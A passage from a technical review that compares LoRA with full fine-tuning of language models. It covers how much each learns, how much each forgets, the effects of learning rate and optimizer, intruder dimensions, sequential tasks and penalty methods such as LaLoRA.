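Third, low-rank training learns less well when it leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab compared two adapters on Llama-3.1-8B. One had rank 256 and covered only the attention matrices, with about 250 million trainable weights. The other had rank 128 and covered only the feed-forward matrices, with about 240 million. The feed-forward adapter learned clearly better, and adding attention to it brought no further gain. The lab tentatively suggests that the layers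 with the most weights most influence how the model's outputs change early in fine-tuning, so an adapter that leaves them out would train differently from full fine-tuning from the start, whatever its rank.

LoRA needs less arithmetic than full fine-tuning. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token, while LoRA at rank r takes 2N² + 6Nr. With N at 4096, LoRA saves about 33% at rank 16 and 21% at rank 256. This doesn't always make training faster in practice, since Biderman and colleagues measured LoRA as slower than full fine-tuning.

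### Where the boundary lies

With a few thousand supervised examples, LoRA does almost as well as full fine-tuning, but probably not quite as well. O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a company that trains and hosts models, used 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning had a loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but the average gap was only 0.008 in the smallest model and 0.003 in the largest. At rank 64, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Raising the rank helped up to about 64 and made almost no difference beyond that, though the researchers did not retune the learning rate for each rank.

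More training data requires a higher rank. In *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), adapters trained to answer questions about documents from memory needed about twice the rank when the number of documents doubled. This was a small test, with at most 99 documents and one run per setting. At a much larger scale, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that rank-32 LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on a mathematics competition after an eight-billion-weight model was trained on solutions to 400,000 reasoning prompts. The run used large batches, so lack of capacity may not be the only cause.

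The most serious challenge comes from tasks that require the model to follow a procedure over many turns of conversation. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models to book travel, solve technical problems and handle insurance claims, using between 1,912 and 6,264 conversations per task. Another model then graded how well they carried out the procedure, from 1 to 5. On travel booking, LoRA scored between 2.10 and 2.54 at ranks from 16 to 128, while full fine-tuning scored 4.11. On insurance claims, the most complex procedure, LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10 and full fine-tuning scored 4.47.

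LoRA nevertheless had the lower log loss on held-out travel conversations, at 0.81 compared with 0.89, so it predicted the wording better even though it followed the procedure less well. If this holds more widely, the log-loss curves in "LoRA Without Regret" could hide real differences in behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues did find that lower loss correlated with higher grades for the models' work, but only among models trained by the same method, so their result doesn't settle whether loss is a fair way to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

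The size of the gap that Dennis and colleagues found is less certain than its direction. They used the same learning rate for LoRA at every rank and set α to twice the rank, which cancels LoRA's division by the rank. With this scaling, the theory of Chen and colleagues implies that the best learning rate at rank 128 is about a third of that at rank 16. This could explain why LoRA's scores fell as the rank rose. A second model that graded the same conversations also gave full fine-tuning higher scores, but it scored LoRA's travel bookings much higher than the first grader did, at 3.10 to 3.69.

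In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems and found that a higher rank can cause problems. With a batch size of 64, rank 1 reached 79.3% accuracy and full fine-tuning 77.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The table gives accuracy (in percent) at higher ranks and with larger batches.

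| LoRA rank | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 128 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The adapters with the most capacity failed first, so too little capacity can't explain these failures. Thinking Machines Lab trained the same base model on a broader version of the same dataset and found that LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically. But the lab chose the best learning rate for each rank, while Kazakov and Javat used one rate throughout and made a single pass through the data, so larger batches also meant fewer updates. Kazakov and Javat accept that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse.

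Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, disagree with the lab about the smallest adapters. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, they found that rank-1 adapters limited reasoning. LoRA at rank 32 averaged 42.5% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.9% for full fine-tuning. Their main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, which favours full fine-tuning according to the tenfold rule. Model size may also matter, since Morris and colleagues found that smaller models need larger adapters.

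### Why equal learning does not imply less forgetting

LoRA's protective effect is often explained by the adapter being too small to hold enough to overwrite much of the original model. This is plausible when the adapter runs out of capacity, as in the Llama 2 runs on raw code. But when a small adapter learns everything that full fine-tuning does, capacity isn't limiting learning, and there is no reason to assume that it limits forgetting. LoRA might still forget less in these cases, for example because training it leads to a different kind of solution, but whether it does has to be measured.

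"LoRA Without Regret" reports results only on the new task: log loss on the training datasets, reward on mathematics problems, and scores on a mathematics competition. The lab did not test general knowledge, truthfulness or refusals before and after training. The paper is therefore evidence that LoRA can learn a new task as well as full fine-tuning, within the limits above, but it doesn't show how much of the original model's knowledge and behavior LoRA preserves.

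A month later, the same lab did measure forgetting. In "On-Policy Distillation", it trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. Full fine-tuning on the documents alone raised the model's score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 45%. The lab then tried LoRA to limit the damage, but the LoRA models learned less about the documents and still lost some of their ability to follow instructions.

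*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports a case in which LoRA learned slightly more than ordinary training and forgot more. The experiment compared the two methods on the down-projections of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which are large matrices, one in each feed-forward layer. The adapter had rank 2,048, the highest these matrices can have, so the number of directions was not restricted. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the log loss, so lower is better. The last four columns are tests of what the model retained.

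| Method | Training data | Code | Wikipedia | School mathematics | Czech–English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.97 | 2.87 | 9.18 | 1.65 | 3.86 |
| LoRA | 3.78 | 3.74 | 12.23 | 1.72 | 6.08 |
| LoRA with a penalty on concentrated updates | 3.68 | 2.89 | 9.33 | 1.68 | 4.07 |

Standard LoRA fitted the training data a little better than ordinary training but did worse on all four retention tests. Its update was also more concentrated, with an effective rank of 467 compared with 1,843. When the researchers added a penalty that spread the update over more directions, its effective rank rose to 1,985 and most of the extra forgetting disappeared. The experiment used one model with an unusually large adapter, and the amounts learned were similar but not equal. Still, if confining an update to fewer directions were enough to protect the model, one would expect standard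 LoRA to have forgotten less than ordinary training.

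## Full fine-tuning at lower learning rates: the challenge to the original result

Biderman and colleagues plotted each method at a single learning rate, chosen mainly for how well it taught the new task. A developer who also cares about forgetting might choose a lower one. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a range of learning rates and found that, for any LoRA checkpoint, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held when full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. They compared it with LoRA only on mathematics.

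### Drawing the whole frontier

An optimizer is the rule that turns the training signal into changes to the weights. Llama 2 and most other open models were trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, but some developers now pretrain very large models with a newer optimizer, Muon. To test whether the choice of optimizer affects later forgetting, Liu and colleagues pretrained two copies of GPT-2-small, a model with about 123 million weights, on eight billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. They then fine-tuned both on mathematics, code and general instructions.

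For these small models, learning meant a lower loss on held-out examples of the new task, and forgetting meant a higher loss on held-out web text. Loss on web text covers more of what the model learned in pretraining than three multiple-choice tests do, but it does not directly measure refusals or truthfulness.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for one epoch on MetaMathQA, the mathematics instructions from the 2024 study, and scored it on benchmarks. They tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and four for LoRA at each of ranks 16, 64 and 256, from 0.00005 to 0.0005. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, which gave each method roughly two dozen candidate points for its frontier. The search was fairly even-handed, since LoRA had as many rates at each rank as full fine-tuning, and they were higher, as LoRA generally requires.

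Full fine-tuning with AdamW gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on Llama-2-7B. On GPT-2, with LoRA ranks from 4 to 128, higher ranks generally gave a better trade-off. If low rank were what protects a model, loosening the restriction should have made the trade-off worse.

The trade-off between learning and forgetting also depended on the optimizer. When Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned the two GPT-2 models, each had its best trade-off with the optimizer used to pretrain it, on all three kinds of data. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler optimizer, the models learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning.

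### Why both results can be right

Liu and colleagues reproduced the 2024 finding in their own Llama runs. When they kept only the learning rate that gave each method its best mathematics score, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. At lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more than LoRA and forget less. These lower rates are the ones a developer worried about forgetting would want to try.

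A difference in learning rate can look like an effect of rank. Higher ranks usually forget more, but at the best learning rates for mathematics, LoRA with rank 64 forgot more than LoRA with rank 256. Training at rank 256 had failed at the highest learning rate, so its best run used a lower one, and Liu and colleagues attribute its lower forgetting mainly to that.

### Forgetting as movement across a curved surface

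Liu and colleagues explain forgetting with a standard approximation. Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights, Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L for the loss on the pretraining data. If Δ is small, then

L(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, or slope, of the loss at θ₀, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Pretraining moves the model toward a minimum, where the slope is close to zero, so the middle term is nearly zero too. The forgetting caused by an update Δ is then about ½ΔᵀHΔ.

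How much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on both the direction and the size of the update to its weights. An update in some directions raises the loss on the original tasks a lot, while an update of the same size in other directions barely raises it.

Forgetting grows with the square of the update's size, so an update half as large in the same direction causes about a quarter of the forgetting. For small changes, learning is roughly proportional to the update's size, because the model begins fine-tuning on a slope of the new task's loss. Halving the update therefore gives up about half the learning and avoids about three quarters of the forgetting. This is one reason why a model that has moved less far can have a better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

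To see where rank comes in, take a single weight matrix that changes by ΔW. Liu and colleagues simplify the forgetting it causes to

½ E‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the set of signals the matrix receives when the model reads pretraining text, and E is the average over that text. The singular value decomposition of ΔW has r pieces, of sizes σ₁ to σᵣ, each of which responds to one direction in the input. The forgetting is then

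½(σ₁²c₁ + σ₂²c₂ + … + σᵣ²cᵣ)

where cᵢ is the average squared strength of the old signals in the direction that piece i responds to. The rank r sets only the number of terms in the sum. Suppose that c is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of a hundred others. A rank-one update of size 1 in the strong direction gives a forgetting of 50. A rank-100 update with pieces of size 1 in all the weak directions gives 0.5. The second update has a hundred times the rank and is ten times as large overall, but does a hundredth of the damage.

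### Why the pretraining optimizer might fit the curvature

Adam sets the step for each weight separately, dividing that weight's training signal by the signal's recent typical size, so all the weights move by broadly similar amounts. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally large in all its singular directions. In the simplified theory of Liu and colleagues, each optimizer reaches a given improvement on the new task with the smallest possible update, where size means the largest change to any one weight for Adam and the most that the update can stretch any input for Muon.

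The pretraining optimizer also affects the inputs to each layer, which Liu and colleagues found were sparser in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Muon. In a sparse input, a few values are large and most are close to zero, so the output can change a lot only if the weights attached to the large values change a lot. Adam keeps changes to individual weights small, so fine-tuning an AdamW-trained model with Adam tends to disturb its original outputs less than fine-tuning it with Muon to the same performance on the new task.

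The researchers argue that the adapter's structure prevents LoRA from making the best kind of update for either type of model. Adam evens out the changes to A and B separately, but their product can still be uneven.

Their proof relies on the strong assumptions that updates are small and that the optimizer has a neat relationship to the model's signals. They concede that the second may be slightly too strong. The theorem also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't predict how much worse the wrong optimizer should be. The approximation may fail altogether for runs that cause as much forgetting as the longest code-instruction runs of 2024.

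*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) provides independent evidence that a mismatched optimizer does extra damage. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 MetaMathQA examples, using rank-8 adapters for LoRA, and searched over learning rates for every method. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and average accuracy on five tests of common sense and science. They left out tests on which full fine-tuning caused hardly any forgetting.

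| Method | GSM8K | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 63.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |

With Adam, LoRA learned about two points less than full fine-tuning and forgot about one point less, which is the usual result for a single tuned run. With Muon, which was not used to pretrain this model, LoRA learned more than full fine-tuning and forgot less. Restricting the update helped here, apparently because it limited the harm from an optimizer that didn't suit the model. A developer who has to change optimizers therefore has a better reason to use LoRA than one who can keep the original.

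Keeping the optimizer used in pretraining may not always be better. O'Neill and colleagues found that Muon reached a slightly lower loss than AdamW on all four customer datasets and preserved more general instruction-following, even though most open models are pretrained with Adam. Muon's learning rate was about a third of AdamW's in those runs, which may have contributed.

### Different learning rates, same training loss

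A low learning rate could reduce forgetting simply because the model learns less. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested this by comparing models at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. They trained four models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at several rates on the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. The rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so differences in schedule could not affect the comparison. Each run continued until the model began to overfit.

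At a given training loss, models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. The learning rate therefore affected which solution the model reached, not only how low its training loss fell. When trained on a second dataset, Tülu 3, the models lost ability quickly at the start and then changed little.

Rofin and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal representations had rotated from the original's. They found the main directions in which a layer's representations vary before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the angles between the two sets. At the same training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles, and most of the difference appeared early in training.

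To find out why, they examined points along each of the first hundred updates. As a step got longer, the angle grew roughly in proportion, but each extra bit of length reduced the loss by less. A long step therefore changes the representations more per unit of improvement than a short one. Several short steps can reach the same loss with less change to the representations, although they take longer.

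Forgetting also depends on the curvature of the loss around the starting model's weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that this made models sharper, meaning that the loss curved more steeply around their weights. They estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-weight model, sharpness was flat while the pretraining learning rate was constant and rose when the rate fell. Checkpoints from after that point also forgot more in fine-tuning, as the curvature formula predicts, because the same update raises the loss more when H is larger.

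A direct test failed to confirm that lowering the learning rate causes the sharpness. The researchers continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and sharpness was similar in both runs. They suggest that the runs were too short or that their different training data affected the result.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found the same effect of the fine-tuning learning rate in a much smaller experiment. It trained models with six million weights on English and then Spanish, always to the same loss. Lower fine-tuning rates preserved more English, though each further reduction helped less.

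Neither experiment compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, so they make it more plausible that learning rate explains LoRA's apparent advantage but can't show that it does. Rofin and colleagues also matched their models on training loss, which doesn't guarantee equal performance on new examples.

### How much learning a lower rate gives up

The most useful evidence on larger models comes from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), which measured retention in nine areas, including code, following instructions, truthfulness and refusing harmful requests. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools and fill in their inputs, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by about one percentage point and preserved nine more points of earlier ability. They found the same general pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

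Lower rates did not work as well for every task. On American bar exam questions, the best balance the researchers found for ordinary supervised training gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 points of earlier ability. When they allowed a loss of at most three points, the gain shrank to 7.3. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) likewise reports that a fixed small learning rate severely reduced learning. Training for longer may not make up the difference. Joshi and colleagues found that a third epoch at a low rate helped slightly but did not match two epochs at a higher one.

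They also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that didn't require testing old abilities. They tried three measures of how far the weights had moved, as well as the loss on the new task, but none of these distinguished runs that forgot a great deal from runs that did not. That fits the curvature argument, in which forgetting depends only partly on how far a model moves.

Most of the loss appeared in tests that required the model to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a response to a harmful request, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. Much of the evidence on LoRA and forgetting, including the original 2024 comparison, comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may understate how much forgetting both LoRA and full fine-tuning cause. Joshi and colleagues did not test LoRA, but they list low-rank training among the cases that still need the same careful tuning.

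### The missing test on code

The challenge from Liu and colleagues is strongest on mathematics, where the 2024 study had already favoured full fine-tuning. Their training settings list LoRA runs only for MetaMathQA, on both GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on code, but only to compare optimizers in full fine-tuning. LoRA's clearest success was on code instructions, and none of these studies reran that comparison with lower learning rates for full fine-tuning.

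Qu and colleagues came close. They searched for the best learning rates for both methods when training Llama-2-7B on code, but measured forgetting only after training on mathematics. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) mapped the trade-off on code and four other datasets with 43 learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.01, to compare ways of pretraining. Trying that many rates would also test LoRA much more thoroughly than trying four per method.

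A mismatched optimizer probably doesn't explain the 2024 result on code. Biderman and colleagues used LionW in their main experiments, while Llama 2 was pretrained with AdamW. But Liu and colleagues put Lion in the same family as Adam and recommend it for models pretrained with Adam.

Learning rate is a better candidate explanation for LoRA's advantage in retention. In the 2024 study, LoRA at rank 256 used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning for continued pretraining on code. It used twice the rate for code instructions, assuming that full fine-tuning ran at the best value from the search. It used four times the rate for raw mathematics and five times for mathematics instructions. LoRA retained much more than full fine-tuning only in the two code experiments, where its relative rate was lowest. LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, so it may have retained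 more there because it was in effect taking much smaller steps.

This pattern comes from only four datasets, too few to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the subject. Code caused more forgetting than mathematics even at equal rates.

Some evidence from outside mathematics suggests that LoRA doesn't reduce forgetting when it learns as much as full fine-tuning. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports using both methods to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B new knowledge from four question sets, with SGD at the same learning rate. In total, LoRA learned 551 questions and forgot 705, while full fine-tuning learned 549 and forgot 703. But the experiment used a small model and a single setting, with adapters only on the attention layers. The direct test for code would be to fully fine-tune Llama-2-7B on the 2024 code instructions at several lower learning rates and see whether any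 run matches LoRA on both programming and general ability.

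## New directions in the weights, and forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Shuttleworth and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compared weight matrices before and after fine-tuning to find which changes cause forgetting. They found that LoRA often adds a few strong new directions to a matrix, which full fine-tuning almost never does, and that these directions cause part of LoRA's forgetting. When they trained a model on one task after another, merging each LoRA adapter into it, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

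### Intruder dimensions

The singular value decomposition, which Biderman and colleagues used to study updates, also works on a whole weight matrix:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece turns an input pattern v into an output pattern u, with a strength set by its singular value σ. These patterns, called singular vectors, are directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The u's are perpendicular to one another.

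An intruder dimension is a strong singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none in the original. Resemblance here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. A vector y from the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

maxᵢ |cos(y, uᵢ)| < ε

where the uᵢ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a threshold that the researcher picks.

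In a space with many dimensions, a direction can have little similarity to any member of a complete set. In two dimensions, any direction has a similarity of at least about 0.71 with one of two perpendicular axes. But in 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the original directions has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

To count intruders, Shuttleworth and colleagues decomposed each matrix before and after fine-tuning and took the ten strongest singular vectors of the fine-tuned version. They compared each with every singular vector of the original, counted those whose best match fell below ε, and added up the counts across the model. They did this for the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics, and for RoBERTa models that they themselves trained on six classification tasks.

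LoRA produced intruders in Llama 2 at ranks up to at least 256, and in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none among their ten strongest vectors, even with a generous threshold of 0.6 to 0.9. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics also had none. The contrast is less clear across the whole matrix, where LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders after training on code, the subject on which LoRA had its largest advantage in retention.

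### Intruders and the amount of forgetting

RoBERTa forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, even when it learned the new task about equally well. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and the LoRA models between 86.8% and 87.4%. The researchers measured forgetting by the loss on a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text, and full fine-tuning raised this loss more than LoRA did on all six tasks. But they used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, so a lower one might have eliminated the difference, as it did for Liu and colleagues on mathematics.

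LoRA's learning rate could reverse the result. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on MNLI at several learning rates. The models reached similar accuracy but had very different numbers of intruder dimensions. Those trained at high rates had the most intruder dimensions and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model.

Fixing the scaling constant α at 8, instead of setting it to twice the rank, left accuracy about the same, but adapters of every rank produced intruders and high-rank ones forgot much more. It also left much of a large adapter unused. A rank-768 adapter had an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions its update uses) below 50, compared with more than 100 when α was twice the rank.

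Models with more intruders tended to forget more. Across the learning rates and epochs in the MNLI experiment, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order. For the Llama 2 models it was 0.59. The number of intruders wasn't significantly correlated with accuracy on the new task in either group. These results don't show that intruders cause forgetting or the reverse, because training for longer or at a higher learning rate could increase both.

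### Shrinking the intruders

To test for a causal link, the researchers changed the strength of the intruders after training. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with singular value σ and vectors u and v, and set the weights to

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

where W₀ is the original matrix and ΔW the fine-tuning update. Setting λ to 1 leaves the model as it was, and setting it to 0.3 cuts the intruder to 30% of its strength. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes. Forgetting is the rise in loss on pretraining text that fine-tuning had caused.

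| Model and training data | LoRA rank | λ | Change in forgetting | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 16 | 0.7 | −28.2% | −2.7% |
| Llama 2, code | 256 | 0.3 | −12.8% | −4.3% |
| Llama 2, code | 16 | 0.3 | −37.5% | −1.6% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | −33.2% | 0.0% |

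In the best cases, a third of the forgetting disappeared with almost no loss of accuracy, but the rank-16 mathematics model lost 15% of its accuracy under the same treatment. More than half of the forgetting remained in all these cases, though the researchers shrank only one intruder per matrix.

Two further checks support a causal link. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting but hardly changed accuracy on the new task. Shrinking an original singular vector of similar strength also increased forgetting, so weakening just any strong direction doesn't help. The second check is somewhat easy to pass, because the original vectors are part of what the model learned in pretraining. A harder check would shrink another part of the adapter's update by the same amount.

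### How strong an update has to be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, ran something closer to that harder check. They first worked out how strong an update must be to create an intruder. If one multiplies an adapter's update by s, the first intruder should appear in a matrix at about

s* = θ / (γσ₁)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of BA, γ is the usual factor α/r, and θ is a threshold calculated from the singular values of the original matrix. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already have created an intruder at its normal strength. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of the matrices.

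The formula explains why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and the strongest new direction reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA has to fit a comparable change into at most r directions, so each direction is stronger.

Xie and Alanwar then strengthened an adapter by adding the same total amount of update either to the matrices above their thresholds or to those below. In Mistral-7B, with the update at twice its normal strength, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they added to the matrices above and to 39 when they added to those below. The location of the update therefore mattered as well as its size. Location mattered much less in Qwen and Llama, where adding to the matrices above did about 1.5 times as much damage as adding to those below.

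Under the same training settings at rank 256, the share of matrices with intruders ranged from none in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral. Mistral also forgot a great deal, and its HellaSwag score fell from 62.6% to 53.4% after training on mathematics. Capping α in each matrix to keep the update below its threshold raised the score to around 58%. Halving the learning rate instead raised it to 59.0%, improved accuracy on school mathematics from 64.6% to 68.8%, and cut the share of matrices with intruders to 27%. A developer can therefore avoid most intruders without finding them, and a lower learning rate is the simpler remedy.

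### Six tasks in a row

Developers often fine-tune the same model repeatedly as new data or needs arise, which is called continual learning. Shuttleworth and colleagues expected intruders to accumulate in this setting. They trained RoBERTa on six tasks in order: MNLI, duplicate questions, movie-review sentiment, social common sense, pronoun resolution and fact checking. After each task, they merged the adapter by adding its update to the model's weights, then started a new one for the next task.

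LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training continued, accuracy on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Training on each task with LoRA had added new intruder directions to the merged weights, while the fully fine-tuned model's strongest directions still closely matched those of the original model.

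The smallest adapters preserved the least, the opposite of what is usually expected from restriction. Merging helps explain this, because the rank limit applies to each adapter separately. Six merged rank-8 adapters can therefore change a matrix in up to 48 directions. The procedure also does nothing to protect earlier tasks, since each new adapter starts from the merged model.

### A sequence in which LoRA forgot less

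In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) reports the opposite result. Pandey trained BERT-base, a small model similar to RoBERTa, on four language tasks in a row and repeated the sequence five times. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA.

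The two experiments differed in much more than the model.

| | Shuttleworth and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Six | Four |
| LoRA adapters | Ranks 1 to 64, on nearly all matrices | Rank 8, on two attention matrices per layer |
| Between tasks | Merged the adapter and started a new one | No merging described |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Learning rate, LoRA at rank 8 | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |
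| Test of earlier tasks | Retrained the final classifier for each task first | Tested the current model directly |

A single rank-8 adapter that is never merged into the weights can change a matrix in at most eight directions, however many tasks it learns. This could limit the build-up of intruder dimensions, but the learning rates may explain Pandey's result more simply. LoRA usually needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and here both used the same rate.

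The reported averages imply that LoRA learned very little, and so had almost nothing to forget. Three of the four tasks could lose accuracy after training, so adding three quarters of the average forgetting to the reported average accuracy gives the average accuracy just after each task was learned. This is about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always choosing the more common answer would also score about 60% on average on these four tests.

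Pandey also trained LoRA on a longer sequence of six tasks. Average forgetting rose to 5.6 points, but accuracy fell by about 36 points on one task, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. About two thirds of the pairs in that test have the same meaning, so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would lose roughly that much.

Measured forgetting also depends on how the model is tested. When Pandey froze all 12 of BERT's layers and trained only the small classifier that turns their output into an answer, the model still forgot 3.1 points, a loss that can't come from damage to the frozen layers. Shuttleworth and colleagues retrained the classifier before each test, so their results better reflect the knowledge left in the main network.

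Neither experiment ran the same sequence with and without merging, so the effect of merging alone is uncertain. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) gives some evidence that merging can hurt performance. Merging a series of separately trained adapters into one model at full strength lowered its score by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval. At half strength, the scores were within the margin of error of the unmerged model's. The study also found that some publicly shared adapters are defective, and that merging one of these can look like forgetting.

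Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids the problem. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained RoBERTa on five tasks in sequence. Standard LoRA forgot between 8.8% and 11.1%, depending on the rank, while separate adapters forgot nothing, because training one didn't change the others. At rank 8, separate adapters also had higher final average accuracy (70.4% versus 66.6%). Shuttleworth and colleagues also recommend this approach. But the developer has to know which adapter each request needs, and a single request can't easily draw on skills from several of them.

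### Penalizing changes to sensitive weights

LoRA limits the number of directions in an update but doesn't steer it away from directions the original model depends on. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, add a penalty that does. Their method, LaLoRA, first runs a small amount of text or questions that stand in for the pretraining data through the model and measures how sensitive the loss is to each adapter weight. It then fine-tunes the adapter to minimize

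new-task loss + (c/2) Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

where wᵢ is an adapter weight, wᵢ⁰ is its starting value, pᵢ is its measured sensitivity and c sets the strength of the penalty. The sensitivities estimate the curvature of the old loss, which largely determines how much forgetting a small update causes. Elastic weight consolidation works in the same way, but LaLoRA needs sensitivities only for the adapter, which makes it much cheaper.

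Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters. They measured retention as the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. The table compares LaLoRA's results, in percent, with those of standard LoRA and of a plain penalty that treats all adapter weights as equally sensitive.

| Method | GSM8K | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 24.8 | 60.9 |
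| LaLoRA, set for retention | 24.0 | 64.9 |
| LaLoRA, set for learning | 25.3 | 63.5 |
| Plain penalty, set for retention | 18.4 | 65.7 |
| Plain penalty, set for learning | 24.8 | 63.3 |

LaLoRA recovered four points of earlier ability and lost 0.8 points on the new task, less than the variation between runs. Knowing which weights are sensitive helped most when the penalty was strong. At that strength, a plain penalty that ignores sensitivity reduced learning by 6.4 points, but a weaker plain penalty did almost as well as LaLoRA. Much of the benefit evidently comes from keeping the adapter close to its starting point.

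The method needs very little data, as one batch of examples from each of the three retention tests was enough. Measuring sensitivity on WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone also reduced forgetting on the other two tests. But all three test common sense or elementary science, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would protect a different kind of behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, without examples of it. The developer also has to tune c, for which the researchers tried values from 1 to 1,000,000.

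### Choosing which components to train

Other methods change the adapter's starting values. Standard LoRA starts with an update of zero. PiSSA, which is meant to speed up learning, puts the r strongest components of the original matrix into the adapter and freezes the rest. MiLoRA does the same with the r weakest components, which is intended to protect the model's main knowledge. Both methods initially leave the model's outputs unchanged, but training then directly changes the chosen components.

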